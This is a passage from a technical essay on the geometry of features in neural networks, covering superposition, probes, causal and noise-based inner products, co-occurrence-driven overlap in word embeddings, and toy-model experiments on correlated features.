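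In the proof, the required width grows with (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3. Most of that factor arises because the proof treats the shared vectors $a^*$ and $b^*$ as two more members of the nearly orthogonal set, so λ magnifies their small overlaps with the other members. If $a^*$ and $b^*$ each get a dimension that no $c_i$ uses, those overlaps vanish, and only two extra dimensions are needed.

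A cosine of 0.9 between two features therefore doesn't prove that they interfere. In this construction, dog overlaps with invoice as much as it does with wolf, so the overlap carries no information about either pair. The shared direction encodes only the total activity of all the features.

The probes still amplify noise. If we rescale the representation vectors to length one, the probes have length 10. Probes made from the $c_i$ alone would recover the same signal with a length of about 3.2, because the $b^*$ part contributes noise and no signal. The proof includes $b^*$ to show that probes can overlap as heavily as representation vectors.

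Garg and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If no representation vector or probe is longer than γ, and every reading is within ε of the truth on every input with at most k active features, then the cosine between two representation vectors is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{1-\varepsilon} + \sqrt{1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\gamma^4}}$$

For γ = 1, this limit shrinks to zero as ε does, so short vectors with very accurate readings must again be nearly orthogonal. But the limit shrinks slowly. An error of 0.01 still allows cosines of up to about 0.15, and an error of 0.1 allows cosines of up to 0.55. At ε = 0.5, which is accurate enough to tell whether a feature is present, the formula exceeds 1 and so doesn't restrict the cosine.

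The formula is closely related to the noise that overlap adds to the readout. When ε = 0, it becomes √(1 − 1/γ⁴). If two features have representation vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.9, each feature needs a probe of length 2.3. Rescaling the probe and the representation vector to equal lengths gives γ = 1.51, and the formula then returns exactly 0.9. Bounding the lengths is therefore the same restriction as bounding the noise, and directions can overlap only as far as the system can tolerate long probes.

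### The causal inner product

One can look for a single inner product that makes the right features perpendicular, instead of choosing a probe for each feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes one for the last layer of a language model. At that layer, the model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far, x, and a vector γ(y) for each possible next token y. The probability of y is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of λ(x) and γ(y).

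This rule does not fix the angles between token vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all the probabilities stay the same if every token vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix A and every context vector by the inverse transpose of A. Subtracting a constant vector from every token vector also preserves the probabilities, because it shifts all the scores for a given text equally. These transformations can change the ordinary cosine between two token vectors a good deal without changing the model's behaviour.

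Park and colleagues use relations between concepts to choose among the possibilities. They define a concept as a contrast between two values, such as male and female. Its direction is the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen". In practice, they average this difference over many word pairs, as their poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs* describes.

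Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely whatever the value of the other. Gender and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product gives zero for the directions of any two separable concepts.

Of the four kinds of overlap in meaning, this definition requires orthogonality only for those that allow every combination of the two concepts. Concepts that often occur together can still be separable in this sense. Concepts are not separable if one entails the other, as mammal entails animal, or if they exclude each other, as red and green do, and the definition does not specify the angles between such concepts.

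Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, restate the concrete formula that Park and colleagues use:

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. Using this inner product is the same as whitening the token vectors (stretching and squeezing the space until they have the same spread in every direction) and then measuring ordinary angles.

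Suppose the vocabulary consists only of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", with vectors in a plane. "Queen" is "king" plus a gender direction, "roi" is "king" plus a language direction, and "reine" is "king" plus both. Even if the gender and language directions are only five degrees apart, the formula gives them an inner product of zero, because the two concepts are uncorrelated across the four words. If we delete "reine", the cosine under the formula becomes 0.5, again regardless of the original angle.

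The formula thus depends on correlations across the vocabulary, whereas separability depends on which combinations of concepts are possible. A vocabulary could contain words for every combination of gender and language but far more words for some combinations than for others, and the formula would then not make the gender and language directions perpendicular. Treating the inverse covariance as a causal inner product requires the further assumption that separable concepts are roughly uncorrelated across tokens.

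The formula is also closely linked to dual probes. Under it, the inner product of u and v equals the ordinary inner product of $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}u$ with v. If u is the gender direction, $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}u$ is a direction in the space of context vectors, and adding it to a context vector raises the odds of "queen" over "king". If gender and language are orthogonal under the causal inner product, adding it does not change the odds of "roi" over "king". Changing the inner product therefore changes the probes, and one matrix supplies the probes for every concept.

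Nguyen and Leng object that the method relies on pairs of single tokens. No single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue, so truthfulness has no such pair. Even a good pair can be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender but also in their first letter and rank in a pack of cards. Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the last layer. They also note that Park and colleagues found separable concepts to be orthogonal in LLaMA-2, but that random vectors are nearly orthogonal too.

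### Whether training chooses the ordinary angle

The training objective doesn't determine the angles between token vectors, but the training process might. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a simplified model of language, where each token stands for one complete combination of yes-or-no concepts. A text settles some of the concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. A graph connects concepts that depend on one another, and concepts count as unrelated if no path links them.

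They prove that the vectors for unrelated concepts are orthogonal if the model predicts the correct probabilities. In the example, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal the inner product of the context vector with the difference between the two token vectors. Those odds stay the same when the text establishes that the next word refers to a royal, because both words do. The resulting change in the context vector must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the "queen" and "king" vectors.

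This argument also holds for related concepts. "Queen" and "king" agree on everything except gender, so fixing any other concept at the value both words share multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. This fits the simulations, where directions were nearly orthogonal even for dependent concepts, given enough dimensions. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues suggest this happens because the vectors for each concept grow long during training while the inner products between different concepts stay small, which pushes the cosines towards zero.

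The theorem compares a direction among context vectors with a direction among token vectors. Concluding that two token directions are perpendicular also requires assuming that each concept has the same direction in both spaces. Gradient descent provably produces this match in a simplified version of the training problem with a particular starting point. In simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts, the average cosine between the two kinds of direction was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2, matching concepts were better aligned than non-matching ones, but the cosines were lower. The conditions can fail in real models, where a token need not stand for a unique combination of concepts. The orthogonal arrangements appeared when there were enough dimensions, so the simulations give little guidance for a space with far more concepts than dimensions.

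### Removing what features share

Another proposal keeps the ordinary inner product but first removes what the two features have in common. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) starts from the intuition that "eggplant" is closer in meaning to "tomato" than to "ennui", but that "eggplant" and "tomato" have no further connection once we know both are vegetables.

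Two vectors a and b are partially orthogonal given a set of vectors C if the parts of a and b that lie outside the span of C are orthogonal. When C contains a single vector v of length one, the condition is

$$\langle a, b\rangle = \langle a, v\rangle\langle b, v\rangle$$

Suppose "eggplant" and "tomato" both have a cosine of 0.8 with "vegetable" and 0.64 with each other. Because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, "vegetable" accounts for their whole overlap, and the two vectors become perpendicular once its direction is removed from both. Statisticians use the same calculation for partial correlation, which measures how two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. Dual probes also use this operation, but a dual probe for dog removes wolf, whereas partial orthogonality removes something that dog and wolf share.

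Jiang, Aragam and Veitch tested the idea on CLIP, a model that matches text with images, using 49,815 words. They chose nine categories of ten words each and projected out the vector for each category name in turn. Similarities fell most among the words in that category. The clearest exception was "food", whose removal also lowered similarities among beverages, perhaps because "food" in the sense of nourishment covers drinks.

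They also looked for small sets of words that account for most of a given word's overlaps. When they projected out the best subset of up to ten candidate words, the average cosine between the remainder of the target word's vector and the remainders of the other words' vectors fell to 0.008. This is weaker than orthogonality, because large positive and negative cosines can average to zero and the algorithm chose each subset to make the average low.

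They had to use averages because the exact version fails when there are more words than dimensions. A word's vector then usually lies in the span of other words' vectors. Projection can make what remains of it perpendicular to what remains of every other word only if the vectors projected out span the word's own vector. This leaves the zero vector, which is perpendicular to everything but contains no information about the word's meaning.

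A theorem in the same paper shows that if each word's overlaps depend on only a few other words, a random projection into fewer dimensions approximately preserves the pattern. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of words, but the constants are so large that the theorem gives no practical guarantee for a space with a few thousand dimensions. For a million words that each depend on two others, and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula requires more than a trillion dimensions even in the most favourable case.

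### When orthogonality under another inner product is trivial

For any d linearly independent vectors in d dimensions, some inner product makes them all orthogonal. If the vectors are the columns of A, the matrix $M = (AA^\top)^{-1}$ defines one, since $A^\top M A$ is the identity. If there are fewer than d vectors, we can add linearly independent ones until there are d. The method works for dog and wolf, for dog and invoice, or for two directions five degrees apart. Since such an inner product exists for any set of up to d linearly independent features, we learn nothing about a model from the fact that one exists for related features.

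The claim has content only if the inner product is set by something other than the features' own directions. The causal inner product meets this requirement fairly well, because its covariance comes from the whole vocabulary, while the concepts come from a small set of word pairs. A larger vocabulary makes the test more demanding. If a vocabulary had only one more token than there were dimensions, with vectors in general position, whitening would place all the tokens the same distance apart. The difference between "king" and "queen" would then be perpendicular even to the difference between "man" and "woman", although both express gender. LLaMA-2, with 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, is far from that extreme, but whitening can still push directions apart for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

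When features outnumber dimensions, a different inner product can change which features overlap, but it can't make them all orthogonal. Under any inner product, at most d non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, and the Welch bound on the largest overlap still applies. For dog, wolf and invoice in a plane, a suitable inner product spaces the three directions evenly and reduces the largest absolute cosine from 0.87 to 0.5, which is the lowest possible. The studies of LLaMA-2 used 27 concepts, far fewer than the model's dimensions, so finding those concepts orthogonal wouldn't show that all the model's features could be.

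### What fixes the measure of angle

Two papers from 2026 argue that a network's activations alone don't determine an inner product. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the last hidden layer of trained networks by an invertible matrix and the weights of the final classifier by its inverse. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between inputs' representations changed by an average of 0.13 in a network that recognised handwritten digits and 0.05 in a small image classifier. In both networks, the lists of an input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change shared an average of 72% of all the neighbours in either list, which corresponds to between eight and nine neighbours in common.

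*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the freedom to choose an inner product depends on the place in the network. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between positions in a text, uses the inner products of vectors called queries and keys. In ordinary attention, transforming all the queries by one invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose preserves these inner products but changes the angles among the keys. KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines, could therefore discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. The same transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, so it gives no reason to distrust angles measured there.

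Yao and colleagues also explain why a probe and a representation vector are different kinds of object, although both are lists of d numbers. If we multiply the representation vectors by an invertible matrix A, we must multiply the probes by the inverse transpose of A to get the same readings. The inner product of a probe with a representation vector then stays the same, but the cosine between them generally changes, as does the cosine between two representation vectors.

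This favours the version of the view that relies on probes. Whether dog's probe responds to wolf doesn't depend on the coordinate system, but whether dog and wolf are perpendicular depends on the choice of inner product. The theorem of Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues is also independent of the coordinate system, because it pairs context directions with token directions, but their conclusion about two token directions depends on the inner product.

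One could reply that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the angles stay stable across training runs. Whitening doesn't settle the matter either, because the angle between two features can depend on which covariance is used. Park and colleagues use the covariance of the token vectors, while Cain discusses the covariance of the hidden states.

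If the purpose is to know how well a system can separate two features, a more principled inner product is one based on noise. Let N be the covariance matrix of the noise in a layer, and define the inner product of u and v as $u^\top N^{-1} v$. If c is the cosine under this inner product, wolf's presence in the code again worsens the best exact reading of dog by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²). Multiplying the representation by an invertible matrix does not change c, because N changes along with the directions. Two directions that are close together under the ordinary inner product can be far apart under this one if there is little noise along the line that separates them. In a trained network, it is hard to decide what counts as noise. Much of it probably comes from the other features that share the space, so it depends on which of them tend to be active together.

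## The view that directions should overlap where meanings do

Sparsity keeps the interference from overlap small, and a suitable probe removes it, but Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued in *Distributed Representations* (1986) that overlap is also an advantage. They granted that orthogonal patterns of activity would completely prevent interference between stored items, but objected that such patterns also rule out automatic generalisation. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with similar patterns for the two apes generalises in the same way without any extra mechanism.

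### How overlap spreads what a network learns

Suppose a linear unit is learning which things have fur. Its output is the inner product of its weight vector with the vector representing a thing, and its weights start at zero. Each training example adds a multiple of its vector to the weights, large enough to correct the output for that vector. After one example in which dog should give 1, the weights equal dog's vector, so the output for anything else of length one is its cosine with dog. If wolf has a cosine of 0.8 with dog and invoice has a cosine of 0.05, those are the unit's outputs for them, although it has been trained on neither. With orthogonal codes, wolf would give 0, and every furry animal would need its own training example. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, describe mapping similar inputs to similar outputs as the essential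 character of networks with no layer between input and output.

However, facts also transfer when they don't hold for both animals. A unit that learns "is kept as a pet" from dog also gives 0.8 for wolf. A lesson about wolf lowers that output to 0, but it also lowers dog from 1 to 0.36. Repeating the dog lesson restores dog to 1 and raises wolf to 0.51. Each further round removes 36% of the remaining error, so it takes seven rounds to bring wolf below 0.05 with dog at 1. Orthogonal codes would need only one lesson per animal. The weights eventually settle on dog's dual probe, which has length 1.67 and magnifies noise by the same factor.

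Whether overlap pays therefore depends on how much dogs and wolves have in common. Let c be their cosine and p the share of dog's properties that wolves also have. After a lesson about dog alone, the output for wolf is c, and its average squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

The average error is smallest when the cosine c equals p. If wolves share 80% of dogs' properties, the best cosine is 0.8, which gives an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.8 for orthogonal codes. A cosine of 0.8 would still give a lower error than orthogonal codes as long as wolves shared more than 40% of those properties. For this simple learner, "directions should overlap where meanings do" means that the cosine should match the chance that what is true of one thing is true of the other.

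Further training can separate properties that all apes share from those peculiar to one kind. Hinton and colleagues give each ape a pattern with two parts, one shared by all apes and one specific to that ape. Suppose the vectors have length one and any two apes have a cosine of 0.8. After the unit learns that chimpanzees like onions, its output for gorillas is 0.8. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, its output for gorillas falls to 0.31. The shared part now supplies only 0.31 of the output for chimpanzees, down from 0.8, and the part specific to chimpanzees supplies the other 0.69. If the unit instead learns that gibbons and orangutans also like onions, its output for gorillas rises to 0.92.

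A designer could get similar results from orthogonal codes by adding a separate process. Hinton and colleagues mention spreading activation, in which activating one concept partly activates its neighbours, and they concede that such a system is hard to distinguish cleanly from one with overlapping patterns. With spreading activation, the connections encode which concepts are neighbours, and the angles between codes do not.

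Their argument also assumes that a group of units represents one item at a time. They note that chimpanzees and onions would be hard to represent together over the same units, and avoid the problem by giving the eater and the food separate groups of units. A layer of a language model often has to represent several related features at once, so the benefits of overlap come with the interference calculated in earlier sections.

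### Dogs are animals

Entailment provides a second argument. Every dog is an animal, so an input that contains a dog should also give a high reading on animal. If the animal feature's representation vector is also its probe, dog's vector must have a positive inner product with it. The simplest way to arrange this is to build dog from animal plus a perpendicular remainder:

$$a_{\text{dog}} = a_{\text{animal}} + r_{\text{dog}}$$

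If both parts have length one, dog has a cosine of 0.71 with animal. Wolf, built the same way with its own perpendicular remainder, has a cosine of 0.5 with dog. If dog and wolf also share a canine part and cat has a feline part, each of length one, the cosine of dog and wolf rises to 0.67 and the cosine of dog and cat is 0.33. Overlap then increases with the number of categories two animals share.

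Unlike a single cosine, this code also records which concept entails the other. The animal vector gives 1 on dog, but the remainder gives 0 on an animal that is not a dog.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) explains that Park and others proposed this geometry for language models so that replacing bird with fish would change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal. This works if the remainders of bird and fish are both perpendicular to the animal direction.

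Strictly, entailment requires only that dog's representation vector overlap with animal's probe. If 100 species had mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, the sum of all 100 would be a probe that gives 1 for each species, and no two species would overlap. But that probe would have length 10 and multiply noise by 10. If each species' vector instead combines equal parts of a shared animal direction and a remainder specific to that species, scaled to length 1, a probe of length 1.41 gives 1 for every species. The probe that picks out one species from the rest also has length 1.41, up from 1 with orthogonal vectors. Overlap therefore makes shared properties much easier to read and individual species slightly harder to tell apart.

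### Why training on text makes related words overlap

A trained network has to learn the overlapping codes that a designer could choose by hand. Hinton's paper from the same period, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, notes that many demonstrations of sensible generalisation had depended on the experimenter picking suitably similar patterns. Hinton's network instead learned its own patterns from a set of propositions about the concepts.

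For words, Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what one popular training method computes. Skip-gram with negative sampling, the method in the word2vec software, gives every word two vectors, w for the word itself and c for its role as a neighbour of other words. Training mixes each real pair of neighbouring words with s random pairs. It adjusts the vectors so that the inner product of w and c, put through a logistic function, predicts whether a pair is real. With enough dimensions, the best solution matches the predicted odds to the true ratio of real to random pairs, which gives

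$$\langle w, c\rangle = \log\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} - \log s$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. If "Christmas" appears near "December" eight times as often as chance predicts, and s is 5, the inner product is log 8 − log 5, or 0.47. For two words that co-occur at the chance rate, the inner product is −1.61.

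Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so the table of all pairs has about 36 billion entries. Vectors with a few hundred dimensions cannot reproduce every entry, so training finds a low-rank approximation (a table that vectors of that size can produce) and gives most weight to frequent pairs.

The formula pairs a word vector with a neighbour vector, so it doesn't directly give the angle between two word vectors. But if "dog" and "wolf" had exactly the same mutual information with every neighbouring word, then in an exact solution their vectors would have the same inner product with every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors span the space, the two word vectors must then be identical. The same reasoning suggests that words with nearly the same mutual information get similar vectors, although Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar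 words large inner products. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves a result of this kind for text generated from a fixed set of topics. Words receive similar vectors if they belong to the topics in similar proportions, after those proportions are adjusted for how common each word is.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a closely related formula for two word vectors:

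$$\langle w_i, w_j\rangle = \frac{2(P_{ij} - P_iP_j)}{P_{ij} + P_iP_j}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that words i and j appear close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The formula holds exactly if there are enough dimensions and the table of these values has no negative eigenvalues. Words that co-occur at the chance rate have perpendicular vectors. The inner product is 1.56 for words that co-occur at eight times that rate, and negative for words that co-occur less often than chance. With fewer dimensions, training keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which capture the broadest patterns.

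The overlap also has causes other than direct co-occurrence. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, the arrangement of the month vectors remained at moderate numbers of dimensions. They argue that the time of year affects how often the months appear with many other words, so the remaining text still contains enough information to place the months.

Word associations in text also reflect categories. Nava and Wyart measured distance in WordNet, a database that links words such as "owl" and "bird" by their "is-a" relations, and found that the average association between two words falls roughly exponentially with distance. The curve they fitted to a small tree of organisms implies cosines of about 0.29 between a category and its immediate subcategory, 0.08 between two subcategories of the same category, and less than 0.01 between "bird" and "flower".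 They proved that, in an idealised tree, the leading eigenvectors separate broad branches before finer ones. Word2vec vectors followed this pattern across many sampled trees, and so did the output token vectors of the language model Gemma 2B.

Their model also reproduced the geometry of a parent plus a nearly perpendicular remainder, using category vectors estimated from the words each category covers. This weakens one argument for the third view. If co-occurrence alone produces the pattern, finding it in a network doesn't show that it developed because it helps with generalisation or entailment. Nava and Wyart accept that the organisation may be useful but deny that it arises for that reason.

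### What a list of features leaves out

Suppose a researcher has listed every feature in a layer and knows exactly when each one is active. On a strict reading of the superposition hypothesis, little remains to explain, because any set of nearly orthogonal directions would work. The researcher could give each feature a random direction and get an equivalent layer.

Critics of this reading have argued since 2024 that such a copy would lack important information about how the features' directions are arranged. In language models, related features tend to have similar directions, and some groups form orderly shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. Later layers may use these arrangements, but a list of features and their activations doesn't include them.

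The researcher could also send the colleague a table of inner products between the features, which determines all the directions up to a rotation. But the researcher would then be conceding that placement matters. For a million features, the table would have about half a trillion entries, and their values would still need explaining. Co-occurrence statistics partly explain these values for word vectors.

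The layer could still be useful with randomly placed features, because later layers retrained on the copy could read each feature with nearly orthogonal probes. However, what the network learns about dogs would no longer carry over to wolves, and each property that many features share would need a longer probe. The objection is therefore stronger as a claim about how efficiently a network learns and computes than as a claim about what it can store.

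### Overlap from lack of room and overlap from relatedness

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for features to share dimensions. Incidental interference arises when a network reuses dimensions for features that rarely occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Structural interference arises when the relations between features make a shared subspace natural, as with the days of the week. On this account, researchers should try to undo incidental interference and preserve structural interference.

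Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, with 120 degrees between each pair. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. Listing five separate directions would hide this grouping, so Ivanov and colleagues recover it from the frame operator:

$$F = a_1a_1^\top + a_2a_2^\top + \dots + a_ma_m^\top$$

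F is a d-by-d matrix that stays the same whatever the order of the features. Its eigenspaces are perpendicular subspaces, and F stretches every vector within a given eigenspace by the same factor. In the example, the factor is 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the line. A feature's spectral measure gives the share of its squared length in each eigenspace. The rock feature lies entirely in the plane and the heads feature lies entirely on the line, so they can't interfere with each other.

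A related quantity is a feature's fractional dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues introduced:

$$D_i = \frac{\|a_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2}$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature perpendicular to all the others scores 1. Rock, paper and scissors each score 2/3, and heads and tails each score 1/2. The scores add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

These tools describe how features share space, but not why. When dog, wolf and invoice were 120 degrees apart, they formed the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors, with the same factor of 1.5 and the same scores of 2/3. Invoice was that far from the other two only because the plane had no room for a third perpendicular direction. Rock, paper and scissors also exclude one another within a single throw, so a network that was only saving space could give them a triangle too. Ivanov and colleagues also acknowledge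 that recovering the full geometry requires features to use up all the available capacity, which they confirmed only in small artificial networks.

Adding dimensions would be a more direct test. Overlap caused by too few dimensions should disappear once every feature can have its own perpendicular direction. But overlap caused by co-occurrence should remain, because in the formula Karkada and colleagues use, the inner product of two word vectors depends on the text, not on the number of spare dimensions.

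### The reply, and the choice of features

Defenders of near-orthogonality can accept all the facts about similarity and still deny that features overlap, by treating "dog" and "wolf" as combinations of simpler features rather than basic ones. The earlier descriptions of the two animals already did this, giving each five properties, four of them shared. If the properties have exactly perpendicular directions, a lesson about dog's fur still gives 0.8 for wolf.

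Olah makes this reply using the example of coloured shapes. In a code with separate features for colours and shapes, a red circle and a red square share the feature for red. He calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition. He argues that generalisation comes from composition, and that the two strategies compete because features that combine freely leave fewer unused combinations available for superposition.

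A linear unit depends only on the vectors it receives, so it responds the same way to two overlapping features as to two sets of orthogonal features that add up to the same vectors. The disagreement is therefore about which list of features describes the layer. Nava and Wyart's word vectors can be described either way. "Bird" and "fish" overlap when each word is treated as one feature, but their vectors also break down into perpendicular components, including one that separates plants from animals and another that can separate birds from fish.

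The same ambiguity affects broader concepts. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions for contrasts such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposites. The cosines between these directions closely tracked the correlations between people's ratings of 360 words on the same scales. Three principal components accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the directions in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one. If the 32 directions had been perpendicular and equally long, three components would have accounted for about 9%. One can describe this as meaningful overlap among 32 features, or as 32 mixtures of fewer, perpendicular features. Principal components are always perpendicular, so finding them doesn't favour the second description. That description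 gains support only if the components correspond to something recognisable, as the splits between plants and animals do.

Describing concepts by shared features could save a lot of space. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties have more than a million combinations, and twenty perpendicular directions could record them all. But when a text mentions several concepts, the sum of their features doesn't record which properties belong together. Suppose dog is canine plus domestic, wolf is canine plus wild, cat is feline plus domestic and lynx is feline plus wild. A text about a dog and a lynx then has the same sum as one about a wolf and a cat. Telling the two texts apart requires something more, such as a separate feature for each animal or a way of binding properties to one another.

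Finer distinctions also require more perpendicular directions than a layer has. A binary tree that separates 100,000 concepts has 99,999 splits, but a layer with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 perpendicular directions. The layer must either leave out the finest splits or let their directions overlap, and splits in neighbouring branches may be related anyway.

Later parts of a network may use one set of features more than the other, which gives some basis for choosing between the two lists. If they respond to "canine" and "domestic" separately, that is a good reason to treat the shared properties as the features. If they respond to dogs in ways that no combination of shared properties predicts, "dog" belongs on the list as well. The direction for "dog" will overlap with the one for "wolf" if "dog" stands for the whole animal, but need not if it stands only for what remains after subtracting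 everything that dogs share with other animals.

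## Whether small networks separate correlated features or align them

Researchers can disagree about which features a layer of a language model contains. In a small network, the experimenter chooses the features, supplies their values and trains the network to reproduce them, so the angle between any two features can be read directly from the weights. Experiments of this kind have produced two results that seem to conflict. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that features that occur together get perpendicular directions when there is room for them, whereas in 2026, Prieto and colleagues found that words that occur together get overlapping directions.

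### Independent features

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained compresses a list z of m feature values into d numbers and then reconstructs the list:

$$h = Wz, \qquad \hat z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The columns of W are the representation vectors $a_i$. Because the second step uses the same matrix, each representation vector is also its feature's probe. The bias b adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$. In the basic data, each feature is absent with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

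Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|a_i\|^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2$$

The first sum measures the error from leaving features out, and the second measures the error from interference. Representing more than d features never reduces the total, so the linear network keeps the d most important features at right angles and drops the rest. *The Persian Rug* (2024) notes that if all the features are independent and alike, the network's error falls linearly with the number of dimensions.

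The ReLU changes the second sum. When feature i is active alone with value 1, the penalty on an absent feature j becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle a_i, a_j\rangle + b_j)^2$. This is zero if the inner product is negative and the bias is not positive, and a negative bias also removes small positive overlaps. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share a single line, each either present or absent. They calculate that giving the whole line to one feature leaves an expected error of p, the probability that the other is present. Pointing the two in opposite directions gives an expected error of 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half.

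A trained network with five features, two dimensions and dense inputs represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features split into small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. The groups lay in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered only with the others in its group.

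### Features that occur together

To study correlation, Elhage and colleagues grouped features into sets whose members were either all active or all absent, much as fur, ears and eyes appear together in pictures of animals. When active, the members still took independent values.

With two pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, the features within each pair were perpendicular, and features from different pairs overlapped. With three pairs in two dimensions, the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. When the members of a pair never occurred together, training gave them opposite directions.

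A one-dimensional calculation explains this order. Suppose two features always occur together, with independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If they point in opposite directions, each feature's reading is its own value minus the other's, with negative results set to zero, and the squared error averages 1/6. If they point the same way, each with a squared length of one half, both readings equal the average of the two values, and the squared error averages 1/24. Perpendicular directions would give no error, but they need a second dimension. If the features never occur together, opposite directions give no error.

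Two features with the same direction have merged, since no decoder can tell them apart. The network preserves only their sum, which is their first principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. In the experiment with three pairs, the amount of merging depended on sparsity. All six directions stayed distinct when each pair was active on up to about 5% of inputs. One pair was merged between about 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three by about 25%. Above roughly 50%, the solution matched principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the components with the most variance.

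A wider network represented correlated features in nearly perpendicular directions, even though it had 20 features and only ten dimensions. The features formed two sets of ten, with correlations within each set, and almost all the overlap was between directions from different sets. Elhage and colleagues suggested that, if real networks do the same, researchers studying one narrow kind of input could treat its features as if they were not in superposition. However, each set had exactly as many features as the network had dimensions, so the features in a set could all be perpendicular to each other.

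A network can also align correlated features early in training and separate them later. With two sets of three features in three dimensions, the network first learned a solution like PCA and later moved to a better one. This was usually an octahedron, with three perpendicular axes and features from different sets at the two ends of each axis.

### Interference that completes the signal

In these experiments, overlap between correlated features is a second-best arrangement that always costs some accuracy. Prieto and colleagues show that it can cost nothing if the features are related in the right way. In the same network, the reading of feature i before the ReLU is

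$$\|a_i\|^2 z_i + \sum_{j\neq i}\langle a_i, a_j\rangle z_j + b_i$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum, $\mathcal{I}_i$, is the interference. If we remove the ReLU and subtract each feature's mean so that the bias drops out, the network's output is Pz, where P is the m-by-m matrix of inner products between the representation vectors. The squared error is smallest when P projects the data onto their d leading principal components, which is a classical result.

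Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the remaining error, the true value minus the reading. Rearranging gives

$$\mathcal{I}_i = \big(1 - \|a_i\|^2\big) z_i - \varepsilon_i$$

If the covariance matrix of the features has rank at most d, their values vary along at most d independent directions, and the projection leaves every input unchanged. The error is then zero, and the interference equals $(1 - \|a_i\|^2) z_i$, which is exactly the part of the feature's value that the signal lacks. When the feature is absent, this quantity is zero, so the contributions of the other features cancel.

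For example, let "dog" be the number of dogs in a picture, "wolf" the number of wolves, and "canine" their sum. Projecting these three features onto the two-dimensional plane where canine equals dog plus wolf gives each feature's direction a squared length of 2/3. The dog and wolf directions lie 60 degrees on either side of canine, so each has an inner product of 1/3 with canine, and their inner product with each other is −1/3. For a picture of one dog, the reading on dog is 2/3 from dog plus 1/3 from canine, or 1. The reading on wolf is −1/3 from dog plus 1/3 from canine, or 0. For a picture of one dog and one wolf, the readings on dog, wolf and canine are 1, 1 and 2.

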